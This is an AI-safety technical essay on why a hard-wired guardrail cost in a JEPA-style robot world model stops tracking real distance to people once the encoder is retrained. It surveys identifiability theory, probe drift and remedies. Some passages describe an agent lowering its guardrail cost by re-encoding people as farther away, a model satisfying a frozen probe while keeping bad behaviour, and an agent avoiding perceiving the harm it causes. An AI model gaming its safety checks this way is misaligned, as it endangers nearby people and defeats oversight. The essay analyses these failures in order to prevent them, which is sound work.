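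**Rescaling.** If retraining shrinks z₁ tenfold, the guardrail starts at ten metres instead of one. On the earlier route past the packer, at distances of 1.8, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.3 metres, the guardrail cost rises from 0.3 to 3.5. Task terms that don't depend on z₁, such as energy use, stay the same, so the weights no longer balance the terms as the engineer chose. If retraining stretches z₁ tenfold instead, the guardrail starts at ten centimetres. The guardrail cost is then zero along the whole route, and changing its weight can't restore the penalty.

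Re-encoding an example does not correct for rescaling. Suppose the example of danger is at (0.5, 1), a safe state is at (1.5, 1), and another dangerous state, in which the robot is just as close but driving faster, is at (0.5, 1.5). Before retraining, the safe state is 1.0 away from the example and the dangerous one is 0.5 away. If retraining shrinks z₁ tenfold, the safe state is only 0.1 away while the dangerous one is still 0.5 away, so the safe state now counts as more similar to the example.

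LeWM's Gaussian penalty doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the spread of the latent states over the training images, not their scale in metres. If the robot moves from a storeroom where distances to people vary by about a metre to a hall where they vary by ten, and the encoder is retrained there, a coordinate that encodes distance has to change about a tenth as much per metre to keep a variance of 1.

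**Merging.** Suppose the robot trains for months on night shifts in an empty building, and its new encoder keeps only the speed. The states (0.2, 2) and (4, 2) both become 2. Their costs should be 0.8 and 0, but any read-out from the new latent state has to give them the same cost. At best, that cost is an average, which is 0.04 if somebody is as close as 0.2 in one of every twenty such situations. The cart that left its track is another example of this problem.

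Retraining can also split situations that the old encoder merged. Suppose the old encoder gave one distance per person, and the new one gives two, one to the person's body and one to whatever the person is carrying. For a packer with empty hands, the two are equal. For a packer who stands 1.4 metres away with the end of a ladder at 0.6 metres, the guardrail's cost is either 0 or 0.4, depending on which distance the formula uses. The engineer never chose between them because the old state contained only one distance, and the old labels don't determine which is right. Somebody has to decide what the guardrail was meant to protect, which is closely related to the question of how to interpret goals when the ontology changes.

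### How far training determines the latent state

How often an encoder rotates or merges states depends partly on what its training objective leaves undetermined. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) identify what is left undetermined by LeJEPA, the method that LeWM extends to planning with actions. LeJEPA has no predictor. It trains an encoder to give similar latent states to two related observations, such as successive video frames, while the SIGReg penalty keeps those states Gaussian.

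Their theorem concerns a world with N hidden variables, which an unknown process (a camera, say) turns into images. It makes three general assumptions:

- The variables are independent of one another.
- They have the same distribution at both moments.
- Each variable's change consists of a predictable part and independent noise.

For the main result, the variables z must also be standard Gaussian and change according to

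z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ is the correlation between the two moments and η is fresh Gaussian noise.

Let h(z) be the latent state the encoder produces when the world is in state z. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among all encoders with a standard Gaussian output, the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. An encoder reaches this minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. Training to the optimum therefore achieves a form of linear identifiability, in which the encoder recovers every hidden variable but each latent number may mix several of them.

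The proof shows that any distortion other than a rotation or reflection makes the loss higher. A low loss requires each latent number to stay correlated from one moment to the next. Any such number, viewed as a function of the Gaussian variables, is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃ … of its variance, its correlation with its later value is

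w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output coordinate has a correlation of 0.9. If a fifth of its variance comes from a quadratic part, the correlation drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. The optimum is therefore linear. Because the output must be Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, the linear map can only be a rotation or reflection.

Training never reaches the optimum exactly, so the researchers also prove an approximate version. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the latent states differs from the ideal by ε, then for some rotation or reflection Q

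average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12, compared with a total variance of N. So a nearly optimal encoder is also nearly a rotation of the true latent variables. But the bound limits only the average error, which is not enough for planning.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that satisfy the three general assumptions, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. In simulations that met the conditions, a linear read-out recovered more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 2,048 variables. They then trained encoders on camera images of Reacher, the two-jointed arm. When the joint angles were drawn from a Gaussian, linear recovery reached an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). With recordings of an arm pursuing goals, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half the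 variance of the latent states. Read-outs from latent state to angle, the direction a guardrail needs, did better, with an R² of about 0.8 for both joints at the best spacing between frames.

They therefore recommend collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk. But a working warehouse robot drives routes chosen for its tasks, and few operators would want it to explore at random near people.

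### Directions, angles and too few dimensions

Many physical variables cannot be Gaussian. A joint angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, and a viewing direction is a point on a sphere. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such variables. It replaces the Gaussian target with the variables' own distribution, such as a uniform distribution on a sphere, and replaces the steps in z with random motion along the surface. Linear recovery then holds if the distribution and the curvature of the surface satisfy a compatibility condition, and if the state's coordinates change more slowly than any nonlinear function of the state. The optimal encoder is again a rotation or reflection, but it must map the surface onto itself.

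The approximate guarantee is tighter on a sphere than in the Gaussian world. The error bound depends on the gap between the correlation ρ of the coordinates and the correlation of the slowest-varying nonlinear function, which is ρ² in the Gaussian world and ρ³ on an ordinary sphere. With ρ = 0.9, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.171, so for the same excess loss, the error bound on the sphere is about half as large. This advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

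The wrong target can make an encoder merge different states. Nicollier and colleagues trained an encoder on images of a two-jointed arm with a two-dimensional Gaussian target. A linear function of the arm's state predicted the latent states almost exactly (R² = 0.986), but a linear function of the latent states recovered only about half of the arm's state (R² = 0.493). This is probably because two joint angles have four coordinates, a sine and a cosine for each, and the encoder could represent only two. With a target of the right shape, recovery was 0.996 in five of ten runs. The other five averaged about 0.6, apparently because they got stuck during training.

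Klindt and colleagues observed a similar effect when they gave the encoder fewer than eight dimensions for a simulated world with eight variables. The encoder recovered as many variables as it had room for and recovered the rest poorly, rather than storing a blurred version of all eight. Nobody knows yet what determines which variables it keeps, so an engineer can't assume that the distance to the nearest person will be among them.

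### Why a coordinate cost still fails

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, with an encoder of the form h(z) = Qz, a planner that works on the learned states finds the same optimal plan, at the same total cost, as one that works on the true variables. The theorem, which LeCun co-authored, holds only for costs that do not change under rotation, so it does not fully answer Byrnes's puzzle.

The guardrail max(0, 1 − z₁) changes when z is rotated, as the quarter-turn showed. Taken literally, the condition excludes any cost that singles out a variable. A function that is unchanged by every rotation of z can depend only on z's distance from the origin, which is the average state in a Gaussian world. A distance to a goal also qualifies if the encoder re-encodes the goal picture, because the goal then rotates with the state. LeWM plans this way, so the theorem supports its goal cost but not a hard-wired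 guardrail.

More training cannot remove the ambiguity. If we rotate both z and z′ in a Gaussian world, all their statistics stay the same, so an objective that depends only on these statistics has the same value for every rotation. *DSReg* (2026) states this as a general limit on distributional criteria and proposes a training method that recovers the variables individually, up to their order and sign. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) reaches a similar goal by using the effects of the agent's actions to separate the variables.

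This is progress for guardrails, since one latent number would then represent only distance. But the cost would still have to use the right number with the right sign. Recovery up to order and sign permits both turns in the warehouse example, because the quarter-turn only swaps the two coordinates and reverses one sign, and the half-turn only reverses signs. A few labelled images could identify the coordinate, but somebody would have to check it again after each retraining.

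*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian theory to JEPAs that predict the effects of actions. Recovering those effects also requires the recorded actions to vary enough in each situation. Where they hardly vary, the error in predicting the effect of an untried action can grow in inverse proportion to the variation. A robot whose recordings always show it braking near people has little evidence of what would happen if it didn't brake, and its guardrail depends on predicting that.

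### A frozen actor on a changing latent state

The theory describes what an encoder can converge to, but in practice a retrained encoder might stay close to where it started. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested what happens to a fixed component when the world model beneath it continues to train. The agent was DreamerV3, which, unlike a JEPA, learns to reconstruct images. Its actor is a small network that chooses an action from the latent state. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent might have to unlock a door or walk round lava. Nijjer ran each main experiment with three random seeds.

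When the agent learned a second task without rehearsing the first, its return on the first task fell from 0.96 (out of a maximum of 1) to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12 in the three runs. Nijjer then froze the actor after it had mastered the first task and trained the rest of the agent on the second. The frozen actor's return on the first task still fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. Freezing the world model instead kept the agent from learning the second task at all, though Nijjer tried this in only one run and stopped it early.

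Components that trained along with the encoder did much better. In a sequence of four tasks, the agent stored all its experience and kept training its world model on it, a method called replay. The world model includes a reward head, a read-out that predicts the reward. Nijjer measured the reward head's discrimination, the average predicted reward at real successes minus the average at moments without reward. On the task that the actor forgot in every run, the final discrimination was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value when the agent first learned the task. The reward head also predicted no false rewards when the actor failed. A separate probe showed that old action preferences no longer worked on newly encoded images of that task, so the reward head's accuracy did not depend on a stable latent space.

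The two results do not isolate the effect of freezing, because the reward heads had replay and the frozen actor did not. Without replay, the encoder may have lost the information about the first task. That would be merging, and no read-out could then have worked. Frozen actors also did better when replay continued. In another test, the agent stored a frozen copy of the actor for each task. With the right copy selected, it passed all four tasks in all five runs, although its average on the hardest task was 0.62, just above the pass mark of 0.6.

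A component can also degrade while it is still being trained. With replay, the ordinary actor was trained throughout, but its scores on the hardest task still fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Nijjer attributes the drop to reinforcement learning. With the world model frozen, further reinforcement learning inside it did not restore the lost skill in any of the three runs, but training the actor to copy its own best imagined attempts restored it in all three.

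A guardrail fitted to old latent states can also stop working even if nobody changes it, but the numbers here don't carry over to guardrails. An actor has to choose well at every step, so its errors accumulate, while a guardrail can do its job if it scores dangerous states high enough. The reward head was not hard-wired, and it had a correct label for every replayed moment, which a detector for joy or pain would lack.

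The frozen actor most closely resembles LeCun's policy module. If the encoder changes and the policy module does not, the module's quick actions may become wrong even if the guardrail has its own sensor, because the cost plays no part in choosing those actions.

### How much of the change is rotation

Researchers have measured drift in more detail in language models, where a probe serves as the fixed cost. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that fixed probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since a linear map with an offset, fitted between old and new internal states, restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the space along 16 to 64 directions, so the drift combined the first two warehouse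 cases.

Dingeto also produced a case of merging. One training objective pushed the model's internal states towards their own imperfect reconstructions, and afterwards even newly fitted probes were less accurate. The model still predicted text as well as before, so the problem could not be detected from its ordinary performance.

Rotation can explain more of the difference in other settings. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used rotation alone to move probes between six separately trained language models. On the core tasks, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained on the target model. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), further training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe scored 0.792. Refitting thus recovered about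 half of the loss, but the experiment does not show how much of the rest is lost information.

Some fixed probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's performance on a task from its internal states. A probe fitted at step 200,000 still scored about 0.75 on the final version of the model, where 0.5 is chance. Drift evidently does not always make a fixed probe useless, though 0.75 would be a poor score for a person detector.

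A small shift in an observation's encoding can change a smooth cost only slightly. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the bound: if a function's slope is never steeper than L, and retraining moves the encoding by a distance m, the function's value changes by at most L × m. The warehouse guardrail has L = 1, so an update that moves a state by 0.05 can change its cost by at most 0.05. The quarter-turn moved the state (0.2, 2) by about 2.8, so the bound allowed the cost to fall by the full 0.8.

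Small changes can add up. The same work cites earlier findings that random variation in training can make a representation drift like a random walk. Its typical displacement is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training would move it about twice as far. In an experiment with a language model, an extra reward term varied 43 times as much over 1,000 steps when it used the changing model's internal vectors as when it used those of a frozen copy.

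### Outdated states in the critic's memory

Retraining can pass the intrinsic cost's errors on to the critic, and it can also affect the critic through its stored training data. In LeCun's colloquium slides from April 2022, the critic draws its training pairs from short-term memory. According to 2024 lecture slides on the design from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, this memory holds states that the encoder computed or the predictor predicted. It therefore appears to store latent vectors, which do not change when the encoder does. LeCun does not discuss the consequences, but the two-number state illustrates the problem.

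Suppose the robot is three metres from a packer, moving at half a metre per second, and nothing happens afterwards. The memory records the state (3, 0.5) with a later cost of zero. Retraining then swaps the two coordinates, which a rotation combined with a reflection can do, so (3, 0.5) now means moving at three metres per second half a metre from someone. When the critic trains on the old record, it learns to predict zero later cost for this situation.

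The record was correct when the agent made it, so checking it then would not have helped. Repairing the guardrail after the swap would not help either, because the old vector would remain in memory. The damage would be small if the memory covered only a few minutes and the encoder changed slowly. It could be serious if the agent kept records of rare events, such as near misses, for months because it had few other examples.

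Nijjer's agent avoids the problem by storing raw experience and encoding it again whenever it trains. LeCun's agent could do the same with camera images, but this would take much more storage and computation. The agent would also have to recompute the intrinsic costs if the old ones came from a faulty guardrail.

### When the cost trains the encoder

In the cases so far, the encoder changes for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. The cost itself could also change the encoder, in a way that would tend to lower the cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the 2022 proposal, reports LeCun's remark that the agent can pass the cost's gradient back through its other modules and use it for both planning and learning. Planning with this gradient changes only the actions. If learning with it also adjusts the encoder, the agent can reduce a guardrail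 cost either by keeping farther from people or by encoding them as farther away.

To see the second, suppose the encoder computes z₁ = d + b, where d is the true distance and b is an adjustable number that starts at zero. With a packer 0.7 metres away, the cost is 1 − 0.7 − b, which starts at 0.3. Its slope with respect to b is −1, so gradient descent raises b. With a step size of 0.1, three updates bring b to 0.3 and the cost to zero, although the packer is still 0.7 metres away. The planner can then route the robot past people at that distance without penalty.

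The other training terms would only partly prevent this. If b shifted every state equally, the Gaussian penalty would counteract the shift, since it keeps the average at zero. But states within a metre of a person are rare, and an encoder that moved only those would barely alter the overall distribution. The prediction loss would stay low as long as the predictor could learn the altered encoding. A more accurate detector wouldn't help if it took its input from this encoder, because training could adjust that input until the detector output a safe distance.

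Experiments with language models support this concern. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained to satisfy a frozen probe soon satisfied it while keeping the unwanted behaviour, but that training against continually updated probes did improve the model's behaviour.

LeCun may have meant that the cost's gradient should train only the policy module and not the encoder, though his remark is ambiguous. An engineer can ensure this by blocking the gradient at the encoder's output, which is routine. The encoder would then not learn to lower the guardrail cost directly, but it would still drift as it learned to predict new observations.

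## Ways to keep a cost tied to its meaning

### Freezing the encoder or slowing it down

The surest way to prevent drift is to stop training the encoder. The same image then always produces the same latent state, so a guardrail that worked when the encoder was frozen will still receive the same input for that image. The predictor, critic and actor can keep learning.

The drawback of freezing the encoder is that the agent's description of the world stops improving. If the warehouse buys its first forklift after the freeze, the encoder may represent the driver as part of the load, and later experience won't correct the error.

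The compromise mentioned earlier is to slow the world model's learning. Roman Leventov proposed it in the discussion of Byrnes's 2023 critique. He would keep the model's upper levels practically fixed within one version of an AI. He thinks they might have to stay much the same for five years, because he thinks people in general can't realistically adjust to a new kind of mind any faster.

Slower learning lets the engineer check the cost less often. Suppose the engineer tolerates an error of 0.1 in the warehouse guardrail. Its slope is at most 1, so a state can move by 0.1 before the cost needs checking again. If each update moves the state by 0.01, this takes ten updates when they all move it in the same direction and about a hundred when the directions are random. Halving the size of the updates raises these numbers to 20 and about 400, but the agent also learns less from each update.

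Engineers can keep the encoder's outputs fixed on selected examples instead of slowing all learning. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) do something similar for an agent that stores old behaviours and compares them by their positions in a latent space. At each change of task, they freeze a copy of the encoder as a "teacher", then train the live encoder on new and stored episodes with an extra loss term that keeps it close to the teacher. The positions still move somewhat, so Lillo and Cheney also re-encode the stored behaviours periodically.

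A guardrail could use the same method, with near misses included in the stored episodes. The encoder would then change least in situations the engineer has examples of, and could change more elsewhere, including in dangerous situations nobody foresaw. Lillo and Cheney tested how well an agent relearns grid-world tasks, so their results don't show how long a fixed cost would stay accurate.

### Keeping the fixed cost on raw sensors

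The hard-wired cost could use only raw sensor readings, so that encoder drift cannot affect it. A force sensor, for example, gives the same reading for the same collision however the encoder represents it. A critic would keep learning to predict this cost from the latent state. If retraining rotates the latent space, the critic will be wrong for a while, but each new sensor reading gives it a correct target for the new latent state.

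Byrnes thinks animal brains work roughly this way. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain to a "Learning Subsystem" that learns from scratch during an animal's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "Steering Subsystem" with innate circuitry. LeCun compares his intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes puts in the Learning Subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* connects Byrnes's division to an idea its author had in 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

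The hard-wired part could be small. In the comments on his critique, Byrnes guesses that the brain's counterpart of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what those lines are. By comparison, a commenter on the essay *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions of lines.

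Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that such circuitry cannot refer directly to learned concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he considers an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that finds the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where or how the network will store it. The genome, he says, has the same problem with a person's concept of death or family. It could build in a detector for cute faces by wiring a circuit to retinal cells, which are in predictable places, but it cannot build a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about death.

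Turner cites people born blind to answer the objection that brains may develop so regularly that a concept such as "person" always ends up in about the same place. Their brains are organized very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, yet they care about others as much as anyone. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

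Some commenters think he underestimates evolution. One points out that animals had control systems for hunger and other needs long before they had a cortex, so the genome could specify many goals in terms of these bodily signals without searching the learned model. Another suggests "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector responds to roughly the right thing during a critical period and trains a learned circuit that gradually replaces it. This commenter's example is imprinting in young birds, which also shows how the method can fail, since a gosling that sees a human during the critical period may follow the human.

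Turner's argument implies that engineers should not expect to hard-wire a cost directly on a concept that has no sensor. Byrnes is looking for an indirect route. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025) discusses how innate reactions might give rise to human social behaviour, but its examples are meant to illustrate the kind of algorithm to look for, not to be accurate descriptions. Animals are evidence that simple circuits and learning can together produce concern for others, but engineers don't yet have a design to copy.

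The warehouse could try proxy matching with radio tags. All workers would wear tags for three months, the hard-wired cost would use the measured distance to the nearest tag, and the critic would learn to predict this cost from latent states. If the encoder represents visitors and workers similarly, the critic may predict a similar cost near visitors. But if all the workers wear orange vests, the critic may learn to associate the cost with vests instead of people. Some workers would have to keep wearing tags after the three months so that the critic has correct targets when the encoder next changes.

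A sensor measures only the present, so when the agent plans, the score of a predicted state has to come from the critic or from a trained prediction of the sensor reading. The guardrail is then no longer in the fixed part of the cost. The sensor is also open to manipulation. A commenter on Byrnes's critique observed that an agent could leave its cost module intact and still arrange events so that it never perceives the harm it causes.

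### Refitting the read-out

If the guardrail does use latent states, the engineer can refit its read-out after each update. This requires stored images with labels, and the two-number example shows how it works. Suppose the engineer has three images with measured distances of 0.2, 4 and 1 metres, which the old encoder turned into (0.2, 2), (4, 2) and (1, 0). After the quarter-turn, the new encoder turns the same images into (2, −0.2), (2, −4) and (0, −1). The read-out

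d̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

fits all three distances if w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1. The guardrail changes from max(0, 1 − z₁) to max(0, 1 + z₂), and the first image again has a cost of 0.8.

Refitting may not need many labels, even though real latent states have hundreds of numbers. Alpman compared probes transferred from another language model with probes fitted directly on the new one. Depending on the task, about 4 to 57 labelled examples were enough for a fresh probe to match the transferred one. Where the labelled texts still exist, Alpman thinks refitting takes little effort and is usually preferable. A guardrail would need far more examples, because it has to work in rare situations as well as typical ones.

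Refitting can't separate states that the encoder has merged, or settle questions that the labels leave open, such as the one about the packer's ladder. Each refitted guardrail also makes errors in new places, so engineers have to recalibrate any safety threshold they had set.

### Translating the new latent states into the old ones

The engineer can also leave the old guardrail alone and put an adapter in front of it. This takes a saved copy of the old encoder and a collection of images, which need no labels. Both encoders process every image, and the engineer fits a matrix A and an offset b so that

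z_old ≈ A z_new + b

The guardrail cost of a predicted state is then g(A z_new + b). Camera images could be encoded with the old encoder instead, but predicted states need this map because they exist only in the new latent space.

The map that restored Dingeto's outdated language-model probes was a translation of this kind. Fitting it took about 7,000 pairs of internal states and no labels. Probes also failed when moved between separately trained models, in all six pairs, and the same kind of map restored them. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and maps that could adjust only one or four directions recovered almost nothing. Dingeto also cites concurrent work by Duan that found the same drift and the same repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

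Linear translation seems to work for JEPAs too. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on different views of the same environment, with no shared parameters. An approximately linear map still connected the models' latent states, even when the views had almost no pixels in common. If the map is z₂ = Wz₁, a linear probe a·z₁ on the first model becomes (W⁻ᵀa)·z₂ on the second and returns the same number without further training. For 384-dimensional latent states, W has 147,456 entries, less than 1% of the network's size.

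Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that a map is needed because the training objective has a symmetry. If an encoder f and predictor p have zero prediction error, so do the encoder Af(x) and the predictor Ap(A⁻¹z), for any invertible matrix A. Prediction alone therefore doesn't determine the coordinates. They warn that a transferred probe can fail if the map doesn't hold on new data, if it loses a feature the probe needs, or if inverting it magnifies errors. In the warehouse example, if retraining has shrunk the distance coordinate tenfold, the translation has to multiply it by ten, so an error of 0.02 in the new coordinate becomes an error of 20 centimetres.

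Their two models also had an advantage over a retrained robot, because they learned from the same environment. An encoder retrained on night shifts in an empty building may no longer represent people at all, which would leave no representation of them to translate.

The map that fits the paired states best may not be the best one for transferring a guardrail. When Alpman moved probes between six language models, a plain rotation transferred them better than regression and neural-network maps did, even when those maps had up to 20,000 sentences to learn from. The regression and neural-network maps reproduced the target model's states more closely, but they shrank some directions much more than others and so distorted the directions that the probes used. This could easily happen to a guardrail. Distance to a person may account for a tiny share of the variance in the latent states, so a map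 can have a low average error and still get that distance wrong.

A rotation was too rigid in Dingeto's tests but was the best choice in Alpman's. Dingeto's models were small and Alpman's came from four families with different architectures, so the models differ too much for either result to invalidate the other. An engineer with some labelled images should therefore try several maps and keep the one with which the guardrail works best on those images. The images used to fit the map should also include plenty of people close to the robot, as suggested by Alpman's finding that probes transferred better to an unfamiliar test when the fitting sentences came from four domains instead of one.

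After several updates, translating directly into the original latent space is safer than translating through every version in between. When Alpman combined two maps, the median probe kept at least 95.7% of the above-chance accuracy it had with a direct map, but the worst kept only 47%.

Translation is also less reliable for labels that describe the model's own behaviour. For a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, partly because the correct label for the same prompt differed between models. A robot's "within a metre of a person" label should transfer because it describes the world, but the correct label for "able to stop in time" may change with the robot's policy because it depends partly on how the robot drives.

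### Training the encoder to keep a quantity readable

Refitting and translation both require the encoder to have kept the relevant information. Dingeto proposes making this part of training. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear read-outs called heads to the model, and trains the model and heads together:

L = L_prediction + w · L_heads

The heads must predict chosen facts, such as whether a certain word occurs in the recent text, and w sets the weight given to their errors.

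Training a head on the measured distance d affects the encoder differently from training the encoder with the guardrail's own gradient. In the earlier example, where the encoder computes z₁ = d + b, the guardrail's gradient raised b until the packer seemed to be at a safe distance. The head's squared error is (z₁ − d)² = b², which is lowest when b is zero, so training on the labels moves the encoder's output back towards the true distance.

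Dingeto trained a language model with 160 million parameters to keep 64 words readable. New probes, fitted independently of the heads, detected these words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the ordinary model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, so an engineer can't make everything readable without worsening the model's predictions.

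At first, the heads for 512 words reached a low loss without making the words readable. Each word was rare, so the heads did well by always predicting "absent". Dingeto noticed this only because fresh probes failed, and fixed it by giving the rare positive cases more weight. A head for people within a metre could reach a low loss in the same way, because most warehouse images show nobody that close.

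The heads also have to be kept during further training. When Dingeto continued training without them, the fresh probes' score fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000, almost as low as the ordinary model's. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the score at about 0.85 for one group of words and 0.90 for another. The heads did not help words that had none.

The method has not been tried on a planner's guardrail, and the maze experiment that put safety labels into a world model's training loss was less encouraging. RECAP also guarantees only that the model stores the information. When Dingeto altered the part of the internal state that the heads had trained, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A guardrail would need the predictor to use the distance correctly when computing the next state.

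### Removing the freedom to rotate

A guardrail would need less repair if retraining could not rotate the latent space. *DSReg* fixes the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, based on which parts of an observation each latent number affects. Suppose distance affects three pixels and speed affects two others. If each has its own latent number, there are five links between latent numbers and pixels. If a rotation mixes the two, both numbers affect all five pixels, for ten links. *DSReg* estimates these links from data and chooses the rotation with the fewest. In practice, it minimizes their total strength, which is easier to compute. It needs no labels and can be applied to a trained encoder.

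The proof assumes that the encoder has already recovered the world's variables up to a rotation, which the LeJEPA theory guarantees only for Gaussian worlds. It also assumes that no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels, and that their effects on a pixel don't cancel when a rotation combines them. One variable's pixels may include all of another's, so a variable such as lighting, which affects the whole image, is allowed.

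The condition on pixels might not hold in a warehouse. A person can appear almost anywhere in the camera image, so distance and direction may well affect the same pixels. If so, the method would recover the two variables together but not separate them from each other. Its tests so far use simulated or rendered data, and nobody has tried it on a physical robot.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, separate variables into two blocks by using matched pairs of images. The variables in one block are the same in both images of a pair, while those in the other may differ. If z_H is the shared block and z_L the varying one, a rotated encoder's output for the shared block is

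r_H = A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L

Two matched images have the same z_H, so their outputs differ by A₁₂Δz_L. Training makes these outputs agree. If the pairs together cover every direction in which z_L can vary, agreement is possible only when A₁₂ = 0. Because the whole map is a rotation, the other block then can't depend on the shared variables either.

When agreement is imperfect, the size of A₁₂ is at most √(ε/μ), where ε is the average squared disagreement and μ is the average squared variation in the direction that varies least. If ε = 0.0004, the bound is 0.02 for μ = 1 and 0.2 for μ = 0.01, so a detail that rarely changes between matched images can still leak into the shared block.

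The coordinates within a block may remain mixed with each other unless the block has only one. An engineer could collect pairs of images with the same distance to the nearest person but different people, lighting and aisles, and reserve one number for what each pair shares. Under the theorem's assumptions, that number would be the distance in standardized form, possibly with the wrong sign. Two images with different measured distances would be enough to determine its sign, scale and zero point. Collecting the pairs also requires distance measurements, so this method still needs labels.

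In a synthetic test, the average leakage A₁₂ was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for plain LeJEPA. Hua and colleagues also trained simulated robot arms to push a cube. When the camera position changed, the arm using the shared block succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 25% for one using LeJEPA's latent states. These arms imitated demonstrations and did not plan. The method also requires the engineer to know the sizes of the two blocks in advance.

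The remedies differ most in how they handle lost information and distinctions that the old encoder did not make:

| Remedy | Rotation | Rescaling | Merging | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Sensor cost with a relearned critic | Critic relearns | Critic relearns | Sensor still works, critic cannot anticipate | Sensor decides |
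| Refit the read-out | Repairs it | Repairs it | Cannot repair it | Needs new labels |
| Translate the states | Repairs it | Repairs it, may magnify errors | Cannot repair it | Imitates the old encoder |
| Train heads on labels | Heads adapt | Heads adapt | Discourages it for labelled quantities | Needs new labels |
| Remove the rotation | Leaves order or sign open | No protection | No protection | No protection |

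### Checking the guardrail after every update

An engineer can test any of these remedies before a new encoder controls the robot. The test requires recorded images with measured distances that were not used to train the encoder or fit the guardrail.

1. Encode all the images again with the new encoder, score them with the guardrail, and compare each score with the cost that the measured distance implies. Count missed dangers separately from false alarms.
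2. Start from earlier images in the same recordings, predict the later states from the recorded actions, and score those too. The planner works on predicted states, which can go wrong even when the encoded images are fine.
3. If the guardrail fails, fit a fresh read-out on other labelled images. If the fresh one works, the coordinates have moved and refitting will help. If it also fails, the encoder has probably lost the information.

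Passing the test is stronger evidence when the test includes more dangerous images. If the guardrail detects all of 300 independent examples, its true miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But a guardrail that misses one dangerous state in a thousand would still pass this test 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). With 3,000 examples, it would pass only 5% of the time. Passing is weaker evidence if engineers keep adjusting the guardrail until it passes, because they are fitting it to the test images.

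Even a large test set contains only recorded situations. It can't reveal errors on plans that nobody has executed, which a planner's search tends to find. It also lacks hazards that arrived in the warehouse later, unless somebody adds them. If the labels are wrong or incomplete, a guardrail that reproduces them will still pass.

### What "immutable" can mean

LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable could mean that the function, the labels or what the cost refers to must stay fixed. Neither he nor Byrnes draws this distinction, so what follows is analysis and not a report of their views.

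Fixing the function means the formula max(0, 1 − z₁) never changes. This is the most literal reading and the easiest to enforce, since the engineer can store the formula in read-only memory. But after the quarter-turn, it penalizes slow driving. The formula keeps its meaning only if the encoder keeps z₁ tied to distance.

Fixing the labels means keeping the recorded images and their measured distances unchanged. Refitting then replaces max(0, 1 − z₁) with max(0, 1 + z₂), changing the supposedly fixed function to preserve the intended judgments. Translation has a similar effect, because the planner now uses the old formula together with an adapter that changes with every update.

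Keeping what the cost refers to fixed means that the guardrail always concerns the real distance between the robot and people, even when the labels fail to capture it. If the engineers decide that a ladder on a packer's shoulder counts as part of the packer, they have to correct the old labels. This is probably the promise that matters most to the packer. It is also the hardest to enforce, because no file contains the real distance, so somebody has to judge whether a new label corrects the guardrail or changes its purpose.

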